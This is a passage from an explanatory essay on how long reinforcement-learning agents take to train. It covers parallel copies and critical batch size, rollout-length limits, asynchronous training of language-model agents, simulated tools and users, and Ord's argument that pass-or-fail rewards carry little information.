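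The derivation assumes that the training program takes the ideal step size every time. It also treats noise as only harmful, although noise sometimes helps a network escape a poor solution. The critical batch size typically grows at least tenfold during training, because the network learns the easy patterns first and the later ones differ more from sample to sample. Even so, the trade-off curve fitted most of the training runs that McCandlish and colleagues tested.

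### How many copies games can use

They measured these critical batch sizes for games, in observations per update:

| Game | Early in training | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Atari games | 100 to 1,000 | 400 to 8,000 |
| Dota 2, one player against one | 50,000 | 3 million |
| Dota 2, five against five | not measured | over 8 million (estimate) |

The Atari agents acted for five steps between updates, so 8,000 observations corresponds to 1,600 copies. If each copy supplied 256 steps, the amount OpenAI Five's game machines sent at a time, the one-against-one figure would correspond to nearly 12,000 copies. Harder games can therefore use many more copies, perhaps because their situations are more varied.

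McCandlish and colleagues concluded that much of the extra compute for harder tasks may be possible to run in parallel, because Dota 2's noise scale was about a thousand times Atari's, but training a Dota 2 agent took far less than a thousand times as many updates. The final training records support this. OpenAI Five made about 7 million updates over the whole project, while DQN made 12.5 million for each Atari game. The comparison is loose because the two agents used different training methods, but OpenAI Five's far greater experience clearly went into larger updates rather than more of them.

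Extra copies supply more data per update, but in the batch-size test by Berner and colleagues, eight times the data made early learning only 2.5 times faster, so the agent needed about 3.2 times as much experience to reach the same skill. With batches of 123,000 and 983,000 steps, the formula above implies a critical batch size of roughly 270,000 steps at this stage, far below the average for the full game. The speed-up seemed to grow with skill, as the theory predicts, though Berner and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate (the size of each change to the network) separately for each batch size.

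More recent experiments have varied the number of copies while keeping the amount of data fixed. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ten Atari games for 100 million steps each. They used PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, which collects a batch of experience, learns from it in several small gradient steps, and then discards it. In one setup, 8 copies each acted for 128 steps between rounds of learning. In the other, 128 copies each acted for 8 steps, about half a second of play. The setup with 128 copies produced the better agent.

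More copies probably help because they make the training data more varied. One copy's consecutive steps resemble each other, while separate copies are usually in different parts of the game. With more copies, the agents also visited a wider range of situations, and fewer of the network's units stopped responding to any input. Learning from each batch twice as often as usual made the agent worse, but doubling the number of copies offset the harm.

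Extra copies can also raise the level an agent finally reaches. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Kinetix, a program that generates an endless variety of two-dimensional physics puzzles. With the standard setup of about 2,000 copies, the agent stopped improving within ten billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million copies on 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion steps, which is only about a million steps per copy.

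They argue that the agent's behaviour was changing too much after each round, given how noisy its data were, so it kept overshooting. In a simulated walking task, they took an agent that had stopped improving and tightened the limit on how much each round could change its behaviour. The agent immediately started learning again, so neither the network nor the supply of experience had been the obstacle. More copies help by reducing the noise and by making the agent's behaviour change more slowly relative to the experience it gathers.

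None of this requires the copies to act at the same time. Fewer copies could each act for longer and store the results before each round of learning, which would have the same effect but take more time. The larger batches also came with more sequential work. In the million-copy run, each round had 32 times as many gradient steps as before, on batches 16 times the size. Every task in these experiments gave the agent frequent rewards, so the result may not hold where success is rare.

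When the total amount of experience is fixed, larger batches mean fewer updates, which can lower performance. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, Park (2026) trained a large network with four times the usual batch, and it scored lower than with the usual batch in seven of ten Atari games. Park then started training with half the usual batch and increased it as the agent's behaviour stabilised, measured by how often an update changed the agent's preferred action in a sample of 2,048 situations. With three runs per game, this schedule beat the usual fixed batch in eight of the ten games, though some of the differences are within the margin of error.

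Other results are more favourable to large batches. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) generally found that more copies improved performance in a maze task, even with the same total number of steps and fewer updates. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes experiments in which batches of up to 2,048 did no harm to several standard methods if the learning rate was adjusted to match. The useful number of copies therefore depends on the task, the stage of training and how carefully the settings are chosen, and an Atari result is weak evidence about a task as varied as Dota 2.

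### Ten copies and one hour

An agent like Cannell's would have to learn far more varied things than a game requires. In the comments under Byrnes's post on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes and Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, discussed how much parallel copies could help.

Branwen argued that the speed of one copy matters little unless it is absurdly slow. AlphaZero trained in hours because thousands of copies played at once, each at an ordinary pace. Citing the noise scale, he expected an agent that learns many complicated tasks to benefit from almost any amount of parallel hardware. He also pointed to an image classifier that needed 3,000 updates when each used the whole dataset, rather than 117,000 with small batches, which would make training 39 times faster given enough hardware.

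Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about ten copies of a model equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, each copy does something different, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether everything they learned could then go into a single model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn. In the post, Byrnes had assumed the worst case, that brain-like learning can't use parallel experience at all, but he attributed this view to an imaginary biologist and didn't hold it himself.

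Branwen thought the biologist was assuming the conclusion. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, so evolution never had the chance to use parallel learning. Its absence in animals is therefore no evidence about whether their learning methods would allow it. He added that any learner with noisy updates should gain from more data. For example, someone about to enter a deadly maze would want to watch as many other people as possible go through it first.

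Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but he didn't know whether it would cut thirty years to fifteen, five, or two. He said some things have to be learned in order, since nobody can learn advanced algebra before multiplication. By this point the two agreed that copies help and disagreed only about how much of the learning has to happen in sequence.

Whether copies can combine what they learn depends on how long they have been learning separately. If ten copies start from the same network and each computes a gradient from its own hour of experience, averaging the ten gradients gives exactly the gradient for all ten hours together. Nearly all parallel training works this way, but no copy improves during its hour. If the copies instead update their own networks during the hour, the networks diverge, and averaging their parameters may damage what each has learned, because the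 same skill can be stored differently in each network.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system at first collected complete games before learning from them, so its data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old. Berner and colleagues found that gradients from such old data were often useless or harmful. In a later test, even data that was only a few minutes old, or about eight model versions behind, slowed learning considerably. An hour without synchronizing would be a long time for copies that learn this way, though a different training method might tolerate it better.

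A safer approach is to combine the copies' experiences rather than what each copy has learned. The ten copies send back recordings, and one central network trains on all of them, mixed together. VPT's imitation stage worked this way, using recordings from many players. This would probably work well for Byrnes's ten activities, because reading about trucks doesn't depend on having learned to bake.

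Mixing the activities may even be better for a neural network than training on them in turn, because networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones. OpenAI Five and VPT both included safeguards against this. A long sequence of different lessons doesn't always help, either. OpenAI Five trained through ten months of changes to the game and the network, and levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which trained only on the final version.

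Byrnes's point about order still holds. In Minecraft, an agent can't practise with an iron pickaxe before it can make one, and a million copies that can't yet chop wood will only collect records of failure. The Kinetix training program dealt with this by choosing puzzles that the current agent solved about half the time. All the copies therefore practised at the limit of the agent's ability, and the choice of puzzles was updated each round as that limit changed. Copies make every stage of such a curriculum faster, but the stages still have to happen in order.

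Cannell's 20 years are about 630 million seconds. If his agent needs at least that much experience and at least a million updates, its critical batch size is 630 seconds, or about ten minutes, of experience summed across all the copies. At that batch size, the trade-off formula gives a total of 40 years of experience, so finishing in 73 days would take 200 copies, with an update about every three seconds.

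Many copies learning at once might replace years lived in sequence if the agent needs few enough updates. Each update has to wait for at least one new action, so an agent that acts eight times a second would need at least 145 days at real-time speed to make 100 million updates, however many copies there are. Nobody has measured how many updates an agent of this kind needs. The number could be very large, since a brain seems to adjust its connections continuously, but it could also be much smaller than a million.

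For the same reason, the Dota 2 results may not apply to a human-level learner. OpenAI Five could use enormous batches partly because it needed thousands of years of experience, which could be divided among many copies. An agent that learns from much less experience has a smaller critical batch size, unless it also needs fewer updates. SpeedyZero fits this pattern, reaching only about ten times real time on Atari even with many machines.

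### Waiting for the end of a rollout

In many tasks an agent finds out whether it did well only at the end. If every update has to wait for a rollout played with the latest version of the network, there is a minimum training time:

*wall-clock time ≥ updates × rollout length ÷ serial speed-up*

Running more copies doesn't shorten the minimum time for a given number of updates. With eight-hour rollouts, 1,000 updates take at least 8,000 hours, or 333 days, at real-time speed, and 3.3 days at a hundredfold serial speed-up. An "update" here means a whole round of acting and learning, which can include several gradient steps on each batch, as in PPO.

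Cannell's 73 days look very different depending on how long the agent must wait for feedback:

| Length of rollout | Rounds of learning in 73 days at real-time speed |
|---|---|
| 34 seconds | 185,000 |
| 8 hours | 219 |
| 1 week | 10 |
| 1 year | 0 |

If each round had required a two-hour wait, OpenAI Five could have completed only 2,160 rounds in its 180 days of training, instead of about 220,000.

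It learned from 34-second fragments instead of waiting for each game to end. Besides learning to choose actions, the network learned to predict how much reward was still to come. At the end of a fragment, the training program added this prediction to the rewards received so far and treated the total as the result. If a fight left the team in a stronger position, the prediction rose, so the agent could learn from the fight long before the game ended.

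Learning from fragments of a game, using predictions of the result, makes the minimum time much shorter, but the agent still needs to see how games end. At first the predictions are guesses, and only finished games can correct them. A two-hour game contains about 210 fragments, and information about the result has to pass back from the last fragments to the first as the predictions improve. That can take many rounds, although a network that recognises similar positions can speed it up.

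An agent can still learn plans much longer than the fragments it learns from. Training gives less weight to rewards further in the future, and the horizon is roughly how far ahead rewards still count. Berner and colleagues took a skilled Dota 2 agent with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose as they extended the horizon to six to twelve minutes, the longest they tried, though each extension helped less than the one before.

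Another way to get around the minimum is to start copies at different times. Their rollouts then finish at different times too, so the network can update every few minutes even if each rollout takes hours. The drawback is that some of the data is old, because a rollout that began eight hours ago reflects the agent as it was then. Developers of language-model agents face the same trade-off when they let training continue while slow rollouts finish.

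These methods may not be enough if the feedback takes years. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when transformative AI might become affordable, Cotra considers agents with effective horizons of several subjective years. She takes such long horizons seriously because evolution may have worked over whole generations to shape people's ability to learn, so it might take about that long to tell which of two agents learns better. In her formula, the compute required grows in proportion to the horizon.

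She thinks an agent working at human speed needs between one forward pass every ten seconds and ten per second. She expects training with very long horizons to need thousands per second, because it would otherwise take too much wall-clock time. In one of her examples, an agent works on a theorem or a novel for a few subjective years, which might take a few hours of wall-clock time, and then a person judges the result. If each round took two subjective years, a thousand rounds in sequence would take 2,000 years at real-time speed. At four hours per round, they would take 167 days, but each copy would have to run about 4,400 times faster than real time.

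Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network can run about 100 passes per second on 2022 GPUs, at least ten times slower than Cotra's figure of thousands per second. If he is roughly right, training an agent of that size on feedback that takes years to arrive isn't practical, and adding copies doesn't help.

Cotra also gives reasons the effective horizon might be much shorter. People can reward an action now because they expect it to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. An agent can imitate experts whose habits reflect long experience. It might also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long plans, or learn a skill on small problems and apply it to large ones, as people do with the rules of arithmetic.

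Some long-term lessons may also be simple. In her toy example, a simulated creature must learn to control a complicated body, then gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Walking is hard to learn but gives feedback at every step, while "keep going left" takes very little learning. If walking takes 10,000 units of learning and going left takes 10, the average horizon, weighted by the amount of learning, is about 11 steps rather than 10,000.

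OpenAI's Dota 2 agent may be an example of this. Cotra notes that it played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although games lasted around twenty minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Running a company or a research programme may depend more on strategy, so an agent would have fewer quick successes to make up for poor long-term decisions.

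## How long does training take when the agent is a language model working in software?

Published runs that train a small language model to act as an agent take from about a day to a week on eight GPUs. The largest run with published details took 100,000 GPU-hours. A faster simulated world would barely shorten most of this work, because its speed is limited by how fast the model writes its thoughts and actions, one token at a time, and by slow tools such as test suites.

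### From predicting text to finishing tasks

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then works much as it does in a game. The environment is a piece of software, the observation is text or a screenshot, and an action is something the model writes, such as a command, a mouse click or a message.

For a coding task, the training program copies a code repository into a sealed-off workspace and gives the model a description of a bug. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the program adds each command's output to the text the model reads before its next action. When the model stops, the repository's tests determine the reward, usually 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. In a browser task, the model clicks and types on a copy of a website, and a program checks the result, such as whether the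 right item is in the basket. AppWorld is closer to office work. The model operates nine applications by writing code, and tests check whether it did what the user wanted.

Many of these systems learn with a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts one task several times, say eight.
2. The training program scores each attempt.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
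4. It makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. If all eight fail, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason the method needs a pretrained model, which already succeeds some of the time.

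### A world that takes no time

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe what takes up training time in ALFWorld, a text-only household game. A typical task is to find a potato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the fridge. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 16 tasks per training step, with eight attempts at each task, or 128 attempts in total. Each attempt lasts up to 50 turns and the model generates a reply on every turn, so one training step takes up to 6,400 replies.

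The GPUs can process the 128 attempts in parallel, but each turn depends on the one before, so the calls in each training step run in up to 50 successive rounds. The simulator takes negligible time, and updating the network takes only a small share of the total. Over 160 training steps, the model makes up to about a million calls in up to 8,000 successive rounds.

A rough calculation shows that the rounds take so long because generating text is slow. To produce one token, a GPU has to read all of the network's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 4 billion parameters take up 8 gigabytes, which a GPU with a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second reads in 4 milliseconds. Replies in this project could be up to 512 tokens long, so 50 full-length replies would take at least 100 seconds on one such GPU, even if the simulator were a thousand times faster.

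The slowest attempts also delay the others. Failed attempts in ALFWorld usually run close to the 50-turn limit, while successful ones finish in well under half as many turns. The agent makes fewer calls as it improves, but a single failed attempt can still make a training step last all 50 turns.

Zhu and colleagues ran four tests of the agent every five training steps, and each test took about as long as a training step. Testing therefore took up about 44 per cent of the running time, which a figure for training alone would leave out.

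Rollouts take up most of the time in other projects too. *DORA* (2026), a paper on training large language models, reports that they take 50 to 80 per cent of each training step. In an experiment in *PEARL* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters practised on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Rollouts took 81.8 per cent of the running time, even with four times as many GPUs for rollouts as for updates.

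Those rollouts include running code as well as generating text. Tool calls can become a separate bottleneck if too few run at once. The setup in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) stops a model's program after 30 seconds by default and runs at most 16 programs at a time. If 128 attempts each submitted a program that ran for the full 30 seconds, the last results would arrive after four minutes.

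### Learning while the rollouts continue

Synchronous training, the simplest kind, updates the network only after every rollout (an attempt at a task) in the batch has finished. Asynchronous training lets some GPUs keep generating rollouts while others update the network. In the SWE-bench experiment, doing all the updates while rollouts are running would make training at most 1.22 times as fast, since rollouts alone take 81.8 per cent of the training time. Saving more time requires updating the network without waiting for the slowest rollouts.

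The drawback is that the model trains on old, or stale, data, which also slowed the learning of OpenAI's Dota 2 agent. If the system allows only slightly old data, it still has to wait for slow rollouts, but very old data makes training unstable. *ReFlow* (2026) calls this a "staleness dilemma".

A common correction weights each token by its probability under the new network divided by its probability under the network that generated it. If the new network is half as likely to choose a token, that token has half the influence on the update. When the two networks differ a lot, a few tokens can get enormous weights and make the correction unreliable, so developers usually cap the weights.

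*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two asynchronous methods on maths problems. One generates a large batch of answers with a fixed network and then makes several updates from it. The other, PipelineRL, sends new parameters to the generating GPUs after every update, even in the middle of an answer, which the model then continues with the new parameters. Both methods approached about the same final score, but PipelineRL needed much less compute because its GPUs spent less time idle. It worked best when the updates could run up to eight steps ahead of the generators.

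The eight-version lag that slowed the Dota 2 agent's learning was about 32 times as long as this one, because that agent's versions were 32 updates apart.

The GPUs that generate the model's output and the GPUs that train it run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer to reduce this mismatch, the estimated ceiling on the model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

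Developers deal with slow rollouts in several ways:

- **Cutting them off.** Khatri and colleagues limited how long the model could think. At the limit, the system inserted a phrase that ended the thinking and made the model give an answer.
- **Interrupting them.** DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs rollouts and updates on the same chips. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), an update interrupts unfinished rollouts as soon as enough finished ones are available. The company now trains asynchronously on nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks.
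- **Letting old versions finish.** DORA keeps several versions of the network running, so a long rollout can continue with an older version while new rollouts use a newer one. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) extends this to agents whose tools respond at unpredictable speeds, and sends each rollout to training as soon as it finishes.
- **Making one attempt per task.** GRPO has to wait for a whole group of attempts before it can score any of them. DeepSeek's engineers tried starting a new task only when a group had finished, and found that one slow attempt often held up the rest.

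When an agent attempts each task only once, its result has to be compared with something other than repeated attempts at that task. The method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reward, much as OpenAI did for its Dota 2 agent. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses no such model and learns from each rollout as it arrives. With one rollout per task, eight rollouts can cover eight tasks instead of one, but the training signal is noisier. In tests of other combinations of FlashREINFORCE's settings, models stopped calling tools, wrote until they hit the length limit or lost accuracy.

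Agents that work from images have the same problem, and *MintAct* (2026) trains one asynchronously in several kinds of digital environment. It also has to control the mix of tasks, because fast environments finish more often and could otherwise supply most of the data.

### Imitating tools and people

Another way to speed up a slow or expensive environment is to simulate it with a language model. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, trained agents to use online services without running the services. Their system, TRUSTEE, needs only the name of each tool and the inputs it takes. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, generates a task, simulates the user and each tool's replies, and evaluates the agent's attempt.

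If the agent asks for the weather in Seattle, the imitated tool may report light rain when it is actually sunny, but the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, enter the right city and read the reply correctly. Tang and colleagues also made the tasks harder whenever the agent's average reward rose above a threshold. They added tools, made the requests vaguer and made the marking stricter.

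TRUSTEE was compared with EnvScaler, which uses powerful commercial models to write working programs and databases for the agent to practise on. Both ran on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs.

| Model trained | TRUSTEE | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43 hours | 150 hours |
| Qwen3-4B | 31 hours | 140 hours |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 hours | 170 hours |

Tang and colleagues attribute EnvScaler's longer training to its more complex environments, while TRUSTEE's agents took at most six turns. The difference in training time therefore doesn't show that imitated tools run faster than real programs. Two methods that learn from existing examples of single tool calls took 20 to 31 hours in most cases, about the same as TRUSTEE.

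Some of what the agents learned carried over to tests they hadn't practised on. On a test of tool use over several turns, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 39.9 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for EnvScaler. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, EnvScaler did better, at 38.8 per cent against 35.6. Tang and colleagues expect a small imitating model to struggle with tasks that need many tools and turns, because its tasks may be too simple and its judgements may be inaccurate.

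People are harder to replace with simulations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant to converse with simulated users. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had typed to chatbots.

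The assistants then talked with 283 real people, who chose which of two assistants they preferred. People preferred the assistant that practised with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one that practised with the model trained on real messages 58 per cent of the time. In a separate automated test, a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve results, but a larger model trained on real messages did. Role-playing models tend to be more cooperative and predictable than people, so the assistant learns to handle a kind of user it will rarely meet.

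A training run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, or about 600 GPU-hours, and covered about 100,000 conversations of up to five exchanges. If each conversation with a real person took ten minutes, 100,000 of them would take nearly 17,000 hours of people's time. A hundred people working eight hours a day could do this in three weeks, though each would have to be available whenever training required a reply.

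Only two of the eight GPUs trained the assistant. The other six ran the simulation, with two for the simulated user and four for two large models that judged the conversations. Suh and colleagues also trained synchronously, so the run could probably have taken less than three days.

### What an environment costs to build

Someone has to write the environment's software, invent tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible, check the answers, and keep the environment working. Real online services charge for access and change without warning, and Tang and colleagues give their cost and instability as a reason to imitate them. Building custom versions takes expert labour, while generating them automatically takes a complicated pipeline and many calls to commercial models. Tang and colleagues describe these costs but give no figures for them.

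The work by Suh and colleagues allows a partial cost estimate. Training a 14-billion-parameter imitated user took 120 GPU-hours, or $240 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier. Running the imitated user and the judges took another 450 GPU-hours per run, or $900. The 270,000 real conversations used to train the imitated user were free because they were already public, but collecting conversations for a new kind of task could cost far more than the computing.

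Automatic checkers also contain mistakes that take time to find. Tang and colleagues examined 20 of their model's attempts that a rule-based checker had marked as wrong, and found that ten were correct. In seven of those, the checker had required an exact match, and in the other three the official answer was faulty. An agent trained against such a checker would lose reward for doing the task properly.

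Every later training run can reuse an environment, though, so the cost of building it can become small per rollout for common tasks, such as fixing bugs in Python programs. The cost per rollout stays high for work that differs between companies.

### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. They trained models on maths problems with checkable answers and tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

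*score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)*

Here *C* is the compute spent so far, *R₀* is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling the score approaches. *Cmid* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.6, and *B* is 1. It scores 0.4 at *Cmid*, 0.5 with three times as much compute and 0.56 with nine times as much.

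Some choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, while others, such as the formula for weighting stale data, changed the ceiling. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore end up worse in a long one. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the model's performance over the next 50,000 GPU-hours followed it closely.

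Larger models made better use of the compute. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a larger model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The larger model was a mixture of experts, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), points out that the curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond most projects' compute budgets. Before that point, a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits about as well. Predictions for maths were reliable up to about twice the compute already spent, but those for coding and planning, which are closer to an agent's work, were less reliable. The successful forecast by Khatri and colleagues also covered a doubling, so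 neither study is good evidence about a run ten times larger.

The table compares the published runs. The FLOP figures are upper limits, calculated from the chips' peak speeds.

| Run | Rounds of training | Hardware | Wall-clock time | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B (Tang and colleagues) | – | 8 H20s | 30 hours | 240 | under 1.3e20 |
| Conversation, 3B model (Suh and colleagues) | 300 | 8 A100s | 3 days | 600 | under 7e20 |
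| Maths, 8B model (Khatri and colleagues) | 7,400 | GB200s | – | 100,000 | under 9e23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoning | – | H800s | – | 100,000 | under 4e23 |

DeepSeek is one of the few companies to have disclosed how much of a model's compute went into reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute for its R1-Zero model, from early 2025, at 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ten times DeepSeek's figure would be about 38 per cent of pretraining compute, but this is only an illustration because the companies started from different levels. The R1-Zero figure is too old to be a good guide to models released in late 2026.

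### One bit per attempt

Long tasks take more compute per attempt, but a pass-or-fail test gives the same small amount of information however long the attempt was. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most of that information is predictable from the context. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 1e12 parameters, which can store roughly 3e13 bits, and was trained on about 1e13 tokens. Dividing the bits stored by the number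 of tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail test, a whole attempt provides at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

This equals 1 bit when *p* is 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. The model therefore learns very little per attempt from a task it nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

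An attempt at a hard maths problem took more than 10,000 tokens in early 2025, which gives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt, which would give less than a millionth of a bit per token. On these figures, pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token, for similar compute per token.

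Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. The numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less from either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether a program works is always relevant to a programmer, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment hardly matters to anyone.

Partial credit raises the limit. TRUSTEE's three possible rewards can carry up to 1.6 bits, and a score from 0 to 10 can carry up to 3.5. Scoring every step of a 50-turn attempt could provide dozens of bits. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) does something similar, using small programs that correct an agent's mistakes as it works. Each correction is scored on its timing, its form and whether it helped, and the agent trains on the attempts with the best combination of corrections and final result.

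A learned judge can give partial credit on tasks that no ordinary program can score, but it also makes mistakes. TRUSTEE's judge was right 87 per cent of the time on a set of tool-use examples. If its errors fell equally in both directions, a pass-or-fail verdict would carry at most 0.44 bits. Even if partial credit were free of errors and provided 50 bits per million tokens, the agent would still get 60,000 times less information per token than in pretraining.

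Transfer from short tasks could matter more. If a model learns to find bugs in ten-minute tasks, it may need only a few long attempts to learn how to organise a day's work. Training on TRUSTEE's short, simulated tasks improved results on tests with working tools, which is modest evidence for this. Ord is less hopeful because DeepMind's early Atari agents often got worse at one game when they trained on another. He expects reinforcement learning to keep producing deep skill in the areas companies train on, but fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

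Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models. Letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers gave about the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, builds on this comparison to estimate that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

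Low information per token doesn't by itself explain such poor scaling. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, it would start improving later, but each doubling of compute would help just as much. Progress would slow only if each token became less informative during training. That happens when attempts get longer, but probably not by enough to explain all of the poor scaling.

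Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Epoch agrees that using more compute per answer is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model tasks that it couldn't do with any amount of thinking time.

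Progress since then counts against the most pessimistic reading. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time. Ord gives this length as about 1.5 hours for o3. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure. However, companies have concentrated their training on software, so this progress is also compatible with Ord's prediction of deep but narrow skill.

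### A sixteen-hour task is not a sixteen-hour rollout

METR's hours are the time that a skilled person would need. The model's own time depends on how much it writes, how fast it writes and how long its tools take:

*rollout time = tokens written ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools*

A model can take less or more time than a person on the same task. A problem from AIME, an American school maths competition, takes a contestant 12 minutes on average. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem, which takes two minutes at 100 tokens per second. The May 2025 version wrote 23,000, which takes nearly four minutes at that speed. Ord guesses that a model uses a million tokens on a software task that takes a person 1.5 hours. Generating them at the same speed would take 2.8 hours.

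The table shows how long training would take at 100 tokens per second if every update waited for a new rollout and tools took no time. It uses the 160 updates of the ALFWorld run and the 7,400 steps of the long maths run.

| Tokens per rollout | Rollout time | 160 updates | 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2 minutes | 5 hours | 10 days |
| 32,000 | 5 minutes | 14 hours | 27 days |
| 1 million | 2.8 hours | 19 days | 2.3 years |
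| 10 million | 28 hours | 185 days | 23 years |

The last row is a rough estimate for a task that would take a person 16 hours. It assumes that the number of tokens a model writes has grown since o3 in proportion to the time a person would need for the task. Newer models may well need fewer tokens, and companies don't usually publish the length of their training rollouts.

Training on stale data shortens these times. If a rollout can span eight updates, the minimum time falls to about an eighth, so 7,400 updates with million-token rollouts would take 107 days instead of 2.3 years. Faster generation also helps, though it usually means serving fewer copies on each chip. An agent can also split a task among several copies of itself that write at the same time, as long as the parts are independent.

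Rollouts are therefore already the main bottleneck within each training step, but training on short tasks doesn't yet take long. For tasks that take the model many hours, calendar time becomes a serious limit unless a few hundred updates are enough or most of the skill carries over from shorter tasks. In ALFWorld, the 160 updates with plain GRPO raised a small model's success rate from 19 to 59 per cent, and from 34 to 94 per cent when the model had first imitated successful attempts. ALFWorld is a narrow game, though, and nobody has published a comparable figure for day-long software projects.

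Generating text faster doesn't shorten the time an agent's tools take to run. If an agent runs an hour-long test suite five times, the rollout takes at least five hours, even if the model writes instantly.

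## What would it cost to raise a human-level agent from nothing?

Published estimates of the computation needed to train a human-level agent from nothing range from 1e24 FLOP, which would cost about half a million dollars on current chips, to 1e41 FLOP, which a million of those chips couldn't finish in a trillion years. "From nothing" here means that the agent starts with an untrained network and learns by living in a simulated world, without human recordings or text. The estimates use similar figures for how much computation a brain-sized agent needs per second, and differ mostly in how many seconds of experience it needs.

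### How much computing a brain does

Any FLOP figure for the brain is a conversion, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. Cotra uses a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. She draws on a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second.

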